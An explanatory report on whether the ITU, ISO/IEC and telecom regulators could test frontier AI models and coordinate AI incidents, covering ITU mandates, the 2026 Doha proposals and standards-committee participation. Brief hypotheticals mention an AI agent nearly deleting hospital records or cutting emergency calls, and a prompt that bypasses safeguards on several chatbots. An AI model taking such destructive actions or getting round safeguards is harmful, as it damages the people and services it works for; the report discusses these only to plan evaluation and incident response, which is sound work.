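# Could telecom and standards bodies govern frontier AI? The ITU, ISO/IEC and telecom regulators as evaluators and incident coordinators

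## The organisations and the work they would take on

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments disagree about who should check these models before release and who should alert others when one causes harm. Some officials and researchers want new international bodies to do this work. Others would give it to existing technical institutions: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the standards organisations ISO and IEC and their European counterparts, and the national regulators of telephone networks and radio spectrum. These institutions have long settled technical questions between rival countries and companies, and several have begun work on AI.

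Telecom and standards bodies would take on two separate jobs. Model evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Incident coordination means receiving reports of AI failures or near misses, warning those affected and organising a joint response.

### The candidates

The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Governments founded it in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals. It now has 194 member states and over 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations, and has included every UN member state since Palau joined in September 2024, according to PolicyTracker, a news service on spectrum policy. The ITU has three sectors. The Radiocommunication Sector manages the shared use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, the Standardization Sector writes technical standards, called Recommendations, and the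 Development Sector helps poorer countries build and regulate their networks.

Only part of this work is legally binding. A treaty governs radio, and a twelve-member Radio Regulations Board interprets it and settles disputes over airwaves and orbits (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). The treaty binds states, which apply it to their satellite companies through licences. A Recommendation is voluntary unless a country writes it into national law.

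The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are made up of national standards organisations, one per country, and have no founding treaty. Everything they publish is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. In 2017 they set up a joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, with the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. ISO now counts 59 standards from the subcommittee. Its programme includes terminology, data quality, and the trustworthiness and testing of AI systems, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024).

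Europe has three standards organisations, CEN for most subjects, CENELEC for electrical ones and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) for communications. Their standards are also voluntary, but once the EU publishes a reference to a "harmonised standard", a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the relevant EU law. CEN and CENELEC run a joint AI committee, JTC 21, and SC 42 has a group that supports cooperation with it.

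Of the candidates, only national regulators can legally order a company to do something. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio spectrum, authorises radio equipment for sale, and can fine firms that break its rules. Its powers come from statutes that Congress wrote for communication by wire and radio, so lawyers can dispute whether those powers cover AI models. A presidential order has nonetheless referred the question of AI disclosure rules to the FCC, and Germany has also turned to its telecom regulator for AI work.

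### What an evaluation involves

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and plans to release it in two months. Evaluators first need access to it. Through an ordinary chat window, they get the same refusals as any other user. If the developer gives them a version without safeguards, they can measure what the model can do, then test separately how much of that ability users can still reach with the safeguards on. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a group with two leaders in Beijing and one in Cambridge, recommends that evaluators keep those two findings separate.

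Evaluators also need a specific threat to test for, because no test can settle whether a model is dangerous in general. They can test whether it would help a small criminal group break into a water company's network, for example, because that question specifies an attacker, a target and the skills the attacker lacks. They then turn the threat into tasks, such as breaking into a practice network with known weaknesses. They may also use red teaming, in which specialists look for ways to misuse the model.

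A model that fails on its first attempt may succeed with better instructions, suitable software tools or a hundred more tries. Evaluators therefore try to draw out its best performance, a step known as elicitation. This takes skill, and if they do it badly, the model looks safer than it is.

The score must then be compared with a threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which somebody must act. For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, the World Internet Conference wants thresholds in place before deployment. It says in its report that findings can lead to stronger safeguards, limits on use or a postponed release, and it recommends continued evaluation as versions and uses change.

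Evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model if they choose different risk categories, benchmarks or red-team tasks. Agreeing on test conditions and on how to present results would reduce that problem, and standards committees routinely draft such agreements. Obtaining an unreleased model or stopping its release, however, is well outside their experience.

### What incident coordination involves

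Incident coordination begins with a trigger, a rule that specifies which events someone must report, to whom and how soon. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. That definition excludes near misses, but the conference's report recommends sharing them too. For example, if a technician stops an AI agent seconds before it deletes a hospital's records, nobody is harmed, but other hospitals would want to know.

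Suppose a company discovers a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards, and suspects that it works on competitors' models as well. The company has to report it through a secure channel, because the report amounts to instructions for an attack. The recipients triage the report by judging how much harm the weakness could do, how many other systems share it and whether anyone is already exploiting it. They need to order the warnings so that other developers and the operators of affected services have time to act before attackers learn the details. Follow-up means checking that the repair works, finding the cause and adding the case to the tests for later models.

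Much of this has to work across borders, since such weaknesses can spread quickly between systems. The conference's report recommends common reporting fields, specialist contact points in different countries, criteria for escalation, response deadlines and joint exercises. It cites the example of Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization and several countries rehearsed their response to a disease outbreak. Public incident databases serve a different purpose. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that collects and sorts media reports, so events appear in it only after journalists have reported them.

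Developers now test their own models before release, and government AI security institutes, such as the UK's, also test many of the leading ones. Developers and a mix of national authorities handle incidents, and no international body is in charge of the response.

### Five requirements

Both jobs make the same five demands on whoever takes them on, though in different forms.

| Requirement | For an evaluation | For incident coordination |
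|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | To demand a model before release, and to restrict or delay it after a bad result | To oblige companies to report, and to order a repair |
| Access | To the model, including a version without safeguards | To records of what happened, and to the engineers who run the system |
| Expertise | To design tests and draw out a model's full ability | To tell an isolated fault from one that will spread |
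| Speed | Results before the planned release, and again after major updates | Warnings within hours or days |
| Confidentiality | For unreleased models, trade secrets and hazardous test material | For weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired, and for victims' data |

A strength under one heading can sometimes make up for a weakness under another. An evaluator without legal authority may still get access if the developer agrees to it, but only while the developer sees a benefit. Two organisations can also split a job, with a specialist laboratory running the tests and a regulator acting on the results.

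Expertise is harder to build quickly. The World Internet Conference notes that safety research and red teaming depend directly on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. A secretariat that organises meetings for others does not gain these by adding AI to its remit.

Confidentiality conflicts with the way standards committees normally work, because a good standard needs many readers. ISO lists more than 70 other committees that can see SC 42's documents, including those for cinematography and for lifts and escalators. Such wide access is useful for a glossary of AI terms, but it would be a serious liability for a description of an unrepaired weakness in a widely used model. The committees would also find it hard to act quickly because they seek consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on substance from an important party.

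### The case for reuse, and what sceptics answer

A new international body needs a treaty, a budget, staff and voting rules before it can test anything. The ITU already has these, and governments that agree on little else still take part in it. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* records that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states attended the November 2026 conference in Doha that set its work until 2030, and that 158 signed the outcome. The United States and China both won seats there on the ITU's Council and on the Radio Regulations Board, according to Alexander, a former US official who worked on internet policy. By comparison, 29 countries signed the July 2026 agreement in Shanghai that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body.

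*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for an International AI Agency and an agreement on secure chips, both modelled on nuclear institutions. It concedes that governments will not adopt such a system all at once, and recommends incremental steps that build on existing international work. Using existing telecom and standards bodies would fit that advice, at least as a stopgap.

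Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* argues that standards bodies already govern in effect, because the real decisions move into standards work when governments cannot agree on treaties. It contends that China has understood this better than other countries. The article cites Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity standards and complains that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is.

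ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, in print or in preparation. Most of the examples it gives are not closely related to frontier evaluation: AI for managing 5G networks, prediction of speech quality, image coding and spectrum monitoring. The closest are newer projects on security threats from AI agents and a telecom-only benchmarking framework for generative AI. In the same report, the ITU asks for more money to sustain its existing AI activities.

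Sceptics mainly doubt that the authority would transfer to AI. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) classes the ITU among functional or technical agencies rather than general rule-making bodies for AI. Changing that would require the consent of members. The ITU's near-universal membership gives it reach, but it also includes the United States, which is home to several of the leading developers and is opposed. AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. The United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), submitted ahead of Doha, asked for no change to any part of the ITU's Constitution and Convention. Another US proposal would have prohibited ITU work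 in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*.

The world may also not be short of standards-setting, which is what these bodies do best. The World Internet Conference assessed how well 24 countries had prepared to govern frontier AI. About two-thirds had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Fewer than 40% had them for red teaming and safety audits, about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth for controlling deployment. The ratings are based on public information, so they may miss confidential arrangements, and the Conference warns against extending them to other countries. Still, they suggest that the gaps are mainly in testing, reporting and control. A standard can describe good practice in these areas, but someone else has to carry it out.

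An AI mandate could also reopen the ITU's dispute over internet governance, which divides governments that want state control from those that prefer to share decisions with companies and civil society. ITU members have argued for years over whether the organisation should have a role in governing the internet. Before Doha, the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, opposed proposals to widen the ITU's remit.

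*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals that borrow from nuclear institutions, finds that many researchers oppose copying any single existing organisation. Their objection concerns the design of new bodies, so it does not count directly against giving tasks to existing ones. The review suggests that a "regime complex" may emerge instead, a set of partly overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. Under such an arrangement, a standards committee could define the format of incident reports without having to receive them.

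## What the ITU is allowed to do about AI

The ITU can test AI models or coordinate incident reports only if its member states agree that such work is part of its role. Since 2022 they have argued about this mainly over the wording of Resolution 214, which several of them tried to rewrite in Doha in November 2026.

### How a mandate reaches a committee

Two treaties, the Constitution and the Convention, set out the ITU's purposes and structure. Governments seldom need to amend them because the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all member states every four years, can steer the organisation through resolutions. Before the Doha conference, the United States wanted no change to either treaty, arguing that members could change general policy more efficiently by revising resolutions.

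Governments use such resolutions mainly to instruct the ITU's Secretary-General and the directors of its three sectors. They also invite member states and companies to help, but an invitation creates no duty, so such a resolution could not oblige a developer to hand over a model or report an incident.

Each sector also has an assembly that passes resolutions for it. ITU's *Mapping the World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Resolutions* (2026) matches these resolutions with the Plenipotentiary resolutions on the same subjects.

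Study groups of experts from governments, companies and universities draft the ITU's standards, which are called Recommendations. Each study group has a list of standing topics called Questions. Members open a work item under a Question, and the finished text becomes a Recommendation once they approve it. For example, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* is a standard for benchmarking foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. It was drafted under Question 5 of Study Group 21, which covers multimedia among other subjects, and members approved it in March 2025 as Recommendation F.748.44.

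### The wording of Resolution 214

The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). The resolution combined a European draft with one from Canada and the United States, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022).

"Within its mandate and core competencies", the resolution's operative part provides, the ITU should continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" and foster the networks and services that people need to deploy AI. It is hard to read this as covering every AI model, even though ICTs (information and communication technologies) ordinarily include computers and software, and therefore chatbots. The rest of the text describes an "intersection" between AI and telecommunications/ICTs, and refers repeatedly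 to AI "in support of" them. Those phrases would limit nothing if all AI already counted as ICT.

The resolution uses the word "standards" once, in a passage about the work of other organisations, among them UNESCO, the OECD and the parent committee of SC 42. For the ITU itself, it lists studies, information-sharing and training, but the list begins with "including", so it does not rule standards out. The words "safety", "risk", "testing" and "incident" do not appear, and the nearest term is "challenges".

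If a phone company wants an AI model to reroute traffic on its mobile network, checking how often the model makes dangerous mistakes is AI work related to telecommunications on any reading, but checking whether it could help someone make a pathogen is not, even though users reach it over a network. Hacking is harder to classify. A study group could reasonably examine whether a model can break into telephone exchanges, since network security is a normal part of the ITU's work. But the same skills work against hospitals and banks, so an evaluator who examined only the telecom risks would underestimate the danger.

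A similar limit applies to incidents. If an AI agent shut down part of a mobile network and cut off emergency calls, the ITU could collect the facts and pass them to other countries, because under the resolution the Secretary-General must foster the sharing of information and advice about AI in support of telecommunications. A prompt that defeats the safeguards on several companies' chatbots has no such connection to telecommunications. The resolution's only reporting duty is for the Secretary-General to report on the ITU's own AI activities to the ITU Council every year and to the next Plenipotentiary Conference.

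Members also left "core competencies" undefined, so the text does not settle whether they include testing AI models. A government that wanted the ITU to have a testing role could argue that writing test methods is a standards organisation's job. An opponent could reply that drawing out a model's full abilities is a different skill, which the ITU has never needed.

Sector resolutions have stayed within the same limits. Before the standardisation sector's assembly in New Delhi in 2024, Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) proposed that the sector work on AI "in support of" telecommunications/ICTs. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), a regional group of governments, had a different draft, *New Res (AI)*, with a Chinese lead and help from India, Malaysia and Iran. Its title called for work "to ensure" the safety and trustworthiness of AI in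 telecommunications/ICTs. The resolution that ITU (2024) published, WTSA Resolution 101, has almost the same title as the Australian, Canadian and US draft. The APT title would have added safety to the sector's AI mandate, but only for AI used in telecommunications, so frontier evaluation in general would still have been outside the mandate.

The development sector adopted its own AI resolution, number 91, in Baku in November 2025. It commits the sector to technical assistance and training, mostly for developing countries, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*.

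### What the ITU does in practice

An internal ITU review mapped over 100 AI activities, according to the Secretary-General's March 2026 report on Resolution 214, which is also the source of the figure of 470 AI standards and related publications. The best known activity is AI for Good, a platform the ITU runs with more than 50 UN partners. It holds an annual summit in Geneva, start-up competitions and a robotics contest for young people. The July 2026 summit and a parallel UN forum together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

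Some of the other activities in the report are less related to incident work than they sound. For example, the ITU coordinates the AI part of a UN programme on early warnings for natural disasters. One of its tools maps where mobile alerts would not reach people, and has produced results for 33 countries. The report lists no test of a frontier model and no channel for reporting AI failures.

A strict reading of Resolution 214 would still exclude some of the ITU's AI work. Since October 2025 the ITU has taught a course on AI governance, including ethics and law, in which officials draft five-year plans for their countries. It has also worked with other standards organisations on papers about detecting deepfakes. Neither the course nor the papers are obviously about AI in support of telecommunications.

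F.748.44 is a clearer case, because it covers foundation models in general. Its table of contents lists six requirements: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. It also lists chapters on automated and manual evaluation, but has no heading for dangerous capabilities or safeguards. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* reports that a companion standard, F.748.77, followed in December 2025 with a general framework for assessing such models. ITU says on Study Group 21's page about these standards that they are meant to guide industry in testing and selecting products. That would help a buyer compare two models, but a government deciding whether to delay a release would need quite different tests.

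The history of F.748.44 suggests that mandates at the ITU can also grow out of standards work already under way. Its drafters began before the 2024 assembly had agreed a resolution on AI, in a group that deals with multimedia, but members still approved the result. A company or government that wanted the ITU to write a standard on, say, the format of AI incident reports might therefore do better to open a work item than to seek a new Plenipotentiary resolution. Tech Policy Press reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, is leading an effort to turn F.748.44 into a testing system.

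The ITU's most political AI work gets its mandate from the UN General Assembly, which created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN members, and an International Scientific Panel on AI. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN Secretary-General's technology office share the secretariat of both. The ITU helped select the panel's members and worked with UNESCO to coordinate the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next is due in New York in May 2027.

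This puts the ITU close to discussions of frontier risk. According to IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Dialogue that the priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. But a secretariat organises the meetings and supports the panel's working groups; it does not write the findings. Neither the Dialogue nor the panel tests models. The arrangement also lacks the support of the United States, the country with the most to contribute. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that only the United States and Paraguay voted against the 40-member panel when the General Assembly approved it in February 2026.

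### Six proposals for Doha

The ITU's 22nd Plenipotentiary Conference ran from 9 to 27 November 2026, as scheduled in ITU's *Introduction to PP-26* (2025). Members submitted six proposals on Resolution 214. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant writing for CircleID, says they came from the African Telecommunication Union, the Arab States, the European group CEPT, Australia, the United States, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. He calls all but the US proposal modest.

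The Asia-Pacific group did not submit one. APT (2026) lists 25 preliminary common proposals for the conference, on subjects from satellite orbits to child protection, but none on Resolution 214. Australia, China, India and Viet Nam all belong to the APT, so their separate proposals may mean that the region could not agree on AI, though the APT does not explain the omission.

European governments had settled their general position in June. The Council of the EU's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026) calls for an ITU that concentrates on its mandate and avoids overlap with other organisations. It supports the ITU's work with other UN agencies on trustworthy AI, citing the AI for Good summits as an example. The EU also intended to ensure that ITU output was consistent with relevant regulation, with its own AI Act as a starting point. A government with this position would leave the scope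 of Resolution 214 roughly unchanged.

The United States posted a different kind of proposal on 25 October, fifteen days before the opening. Besides banning ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics, it would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the resolution and removed references to shared concerns.

The new term is hard to interpret. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, which describes almost nothing in the ITU's portfolio. Resolution 214 would no longer cover most of what the ITU's AI experts work on if members took the word literally, but the substitution would change very little if they treated it as another name for AI.

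The prohibition would have had larger effects. The ITU could hardly have continued to share the secretariat of a dialogue on AI governance or teach officials to write governance plans. The effect on model evaluation is less certain, because a benchmark is a technical document, but a regulator may later cite it in a rule, and a government could then complain that the ITU had supported regulation. Engineers could probably still have exchanged notes on AI faults in networks, but a common duty to report incidents would be governance by almost any definition.

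The United States had co-written drafts of both the 2022 and 2024 resolutions, and those drafts already tied the ITU's AI work to telecommunications. The 2026 proposal went much further in the same direction, so it was less of a reversal than it first appears. In a separate contribution on the ITU's strategic plan for 2028 to 2031, the United States asked for text that concentrates on the organisation's core mission.

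Rutkowski argued for keeping the resolution. In his account, the 2022 text expressed a global consensus on the work under way and on members' expectations and concerns, and the US proposal would have removed the concerns. A prohibition by the Plenipotentiary Conference would also have left ITU staff with contradictory instructions from largely the same governments, because the General Assembly has given the ITU duties in AI governance.

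### What is known of the outcome

Public accounts of the result give few details. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that member states reached consensus on priorities for the ITU, including agreements on AI. CircleID, drawing on the ITU's closing announcement, adds that the priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability, and technical expertise in developing countries.

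The ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, which contain the conference's decisions, on 27 November, but only authorised users can open them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the conference revised Resolution 214, whether the resolution still refers to artificial intelligence, or whether it now contains any prohibition.

According to the announcement, governments made AI standards a priority, so they probably did not adopt the "super intelligence" proposal in its most literal sense, which would have ended the ITU's AI work. It is much harder to tell whether they adopted the proposed ban, because standards for security and interoperability could continue under it. The 158 signatures on the Final Acts do not show which proposals passed, since each government signed the whole package.

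Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who was Secretary-General when the ITU took on its role in the UN dialogue, won a second term with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. The next regular Plenipotentiary Conference is due in 2030. Until then, any government that wants to widen or narrow the ITU's role in AI will have to work mainly through the sector assemblies, the Council and the study groups.

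### The case for a narrow mandate and for a wider one

Those who favour a narrow mandate worry about duplication. The ITU and its partners keep a database of more than 800 AI standards and technical publications from four organisations, so a company could already struggle to decide which to follow. The EU linked its warning about overlap to UN80, a reform programme meant to stop UN bodies from doing each other's work. The objection is strong against another set of general AI standards but weaker against incident coordination, where there is less to duplicate.

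They also object to government control. Only member states vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference, while companies, academics and campaigners depend on governments to take up their views. AI for Good's new Global Commission, which first met in July 2026, has drawn similar criticism. Tech Policy Press reports that its members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but none from civil society or academia. An open letter protested that "AI governance cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives." One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, said that organisations working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear from people harmed by AI. An incident system that excluded these organisations would miss many of its best sources.

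The argument for a wider mandate starts from the countries that have no frontier developer and no institute able to test a model. They will use the same models as everyone else but must rely on test results from the United States, China, Britain or the developers. They have a seat and a vote in the ITU. At the July summit, a questioner asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

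Developing countries have not so far used their votes to demand a testing role for the ITU. Egypt, which proposed the Baku resolution and negotiated for its adoption, asked for technical assistance and training. The African and Arab proposals for Doha were modest, according to Rutkowski. These governments may regard frontier testing as out of reach, or may have more urgent needs, with 2.2 billion people still offline. Either way, those who want a wider mandate mostly want help using and governing AI at home. The ITU could provide much of that help without examining unreleased models, provided its members do not forbid it to work on governance.

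A few people want binding rules. ITU's *Contribution by HILL* (2025), a submission on "AI red lines" to the group reviewing the ITU's telecommunications treaty, calls for treaty-level provisions on AI. Unlike a resolution, a treaty could create binding duties. But the proposal concerns only AI in international telecommunications services, and it depends on reopening a treaty that has divided members since a 2012 conference and that the EU opposes fully revising. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told a panel at the July summit that binding global frameworks for AI were essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

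## Who takes part and who votes

Any international standard for testing AI models or reporting their failures would need the approval of people who mostly do not build such models. AI developers have no vote in the ITU, ISO or IEC, but they can influence the members who vote in several ways.

### The voting rules

In the ITU, each of the 194 member states has one vote, whatever its size or its contribution to the budget. A state that owes at least two years' dues loses its vote until it pays. Companies and other organizations that join as sector members propose text, speak in study groups and edit drafts, but they cannot vote at the Plenipotentiary Conference or elect the 48-member Council, which controls the budget between conferences. Study groups seldom vote on a standard, so a company that writes most of a draft may have more influence than a state that only attends the final meeting.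 Governments also put company employees on their national delegations.

In ISO and IEC, each country's national body, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in Britain, has one vote and can join each committee as a participating or observing member. Participating members must vote on the committee's drafts and are expected to contribute to its meetings. Observing members receive the documents and may comment, but need not vote. They can vote on a full draft standard when it goes to all national bodies, though the rules give participating members more weight.

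In Europe, national bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC, while companies join ETSI and vote there directly. The European Commission left ETSI out when it requested standards for the AI Act, reportedly because US and Chinese companies had come to dominate it, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

| Body | Who votes | Company's way in | Campaign group's way in |
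|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Member states | Sector membership or a government's delegation | The same |
| ISO and IEC | National bodies | National committees | National committees, or liaison status without a vote |
| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies | National committees | National committees, or recognised status without a vote |
| ETSI | Members, including companies | Membership | Membership |

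### Getting into the room

Individual experts cannot sign up directly for SC 42 or its European counterpart, JTC 21. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who convenes a working group that needs dataset specialists, asks them to seek nomination by their national standards body. Experts who join speak for themselves, but their national committee decides how the country votes.

A US company joins the American committee run by INCITS, a standards organisation. INCITS says all members of the committee may attend SC 42's international meetings. A multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has an office, provided it pays each national body's membership fee.

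Campaign groups can also take part through national committees, or become liaison organisations, which read drafts and comment on them. ISO lists Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) among SC 42's liaisons. EU law also guarantees a place in European standards work for four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests.

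Fees are a modest part of what a large firm spends on taking part. In recent years a company has paid the ITU at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year for full membership of its standardisation sector, or 10,600 as an associate limited to one study group. SC 42 meets in full twice a year, recently in Delhi, Australia and Singapore, and experts or their employers usually pay for the travel. About half of attendees now join online, which avoids the air fare but still takes time.

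Time is the larger obstacle. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards. One thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another compared company specialists who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. A non-profit's expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that just getting access to JTC 21's documents took nine months. In earlier interviews for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), most experts described such barriers as prohibitive for civil society.

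The EU funds some of this work through operating grants, which average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, the consumer organisation, and €366,000 for ETUC. These grants have to cover work on standards in every subject, not just AI.

### Who attends

SC 42 had 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, according to ISO. By September 2025 it had 49 participating members, 26 observing members and more than 800 experts, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Over a third of the members are from developing countries.

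Attendance has not grown in step with membership. In *SC 42 Summary of Plenary Outcomes*, Diab (2023) counted about 250 delegates in October 2023, when the committee had 37 participating members. The 2025 business plan gives the same attendance figure. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) forecast more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts for the April 2026 plenary. If that forecast was about right, roughly half of the 75 members did not attend.

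Some participants do little after joining. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records several people who offered to help with a standard and then gave "no further response". Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that countries in the Global South often abstained, while richer countries sent much larger delegations.

JTC 21 is almost as large. Its November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen had around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN and CENELEC do not publish the participants' names or employers, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee.

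| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among them, while most European firms had only one. The national committees that publish their members are similar, with companies making up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society.

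In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness surveyed participants. In its reply to an inquiry by the EU Ombudsman, the European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Only two months before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

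The two counts may differ partly because they use different categories, since a self-employed consultant could be counted as an independent in one and as a consultancy in the other. Both also depend on who chose to answer or to advertise their role. The task group's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot determine why the counts differ. Neither count shows who does the work. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the standards and at most five write them.

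The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, which wanted the Commission to disclose experts' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes. The Commission replied that it does not have the experts' affiliations, because the platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

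In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) noted that the EU's highest court had required access to finished harmonised standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. The inquiry closed on 25 November 2026, and the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit.

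### Whether the frontier developers take part

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all appear on the British committee, and in 2024 the American committee had a vice chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft, according to INCITS's *AI*. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said OpenAI was "largely absent" from standards work because it had no tradition of taking part and little reason to start. Unlike a phone, which must follow the network's standards to work, a chatbot can work without any agreement between competitors.

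It is less clear whether Anthropic takes part. The company has adopted ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, but that doesn't show that it helps write standards. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 list of the American committee's members, includes neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. The list also omits Google, even though the vice chair is from Google, so absence from it is weak evidence that a company doesn't take part.

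In February 2024, the two companies joined a different kind of group, a consortium of more than 200 organisations under the US AI Safety Institute that also included Google, Microsoft and Meta (Insurance Journal, 2024). Membership gave both companies direct contact with the government's testers, and they did not have to learn ISO procedure first.

China takes part in an organised way. Official guidelines from 2024 set a target of participating in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that a Chinese convenor led SC 42's working group on computing methods in November 2024. But nationality can be a poor guide to interests. SC 42's chair came through the American national body, yet Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that he was a vice president in Huawei's research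 arm. Huawei's presence is well documented, but there is much less public evidence about Chinese frontier laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Roberts and Ziosi found that AI security institutes have only weak links to the standards committees, though the American committee's list includes NIST, the standards agency that houses the US institute. A few specialists in advanced AI risk take part through other organisations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is on the American list, and people from SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI developers' risk management, went to Copenhagen in their national delegations. A government with a security institute could send the institute's testers in the same way without changing the rules.

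### The Office Open XML vote

The best-known fight over an ISO vote was about Office Open XML, the format behind Microsoft's .docx files. Microsoft wanted international approval for the format at a time when some governments had begun to favour open standards for their documents. ISO and IEC had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported.

Microsoft took its format to Ecma International, an industry association in Geneva, which adopted it in December 2006. Ecma then used a fast-track procedure that lets certain outside organisations send a finished specification straight to a ballot of national bodies. The specification for Microsoft's format ran to about 6,000 pages, and the national bodies had five months to vote on it.

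During those months, the number of participating members in JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, rose from about 30 to 41. Most of the newcomers, which included Cyprus, Malta and Pakistan, voted yes. National committees also gained members. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined just before the decision. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part, and said it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish institute annulled its vote because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

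The format still failed the vote in September 2007. Only 53% of the participating members that voted were in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all the national bodies that voted were against, just over the permitted quarter. Both figures exclude abstentions.

The national bodies had sent thousands of comments with their votes. In February 2008 about 120 delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider some 1,000 proposed changes. They dealt with most of these by written ballot, without discussion. Countries then had 30 days to change their votes, and enough did so for the format to pass, with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against.

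Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, mainly over the procedure. The management boards of ISO and IEC decided in August 2008 not to take the appeals further, and the standard came out that November. Meanwhile, some of the new members had stopped taking part. For a time, the subcommittee on document formats could not pass unrelated ballots because too few members returned their votes.

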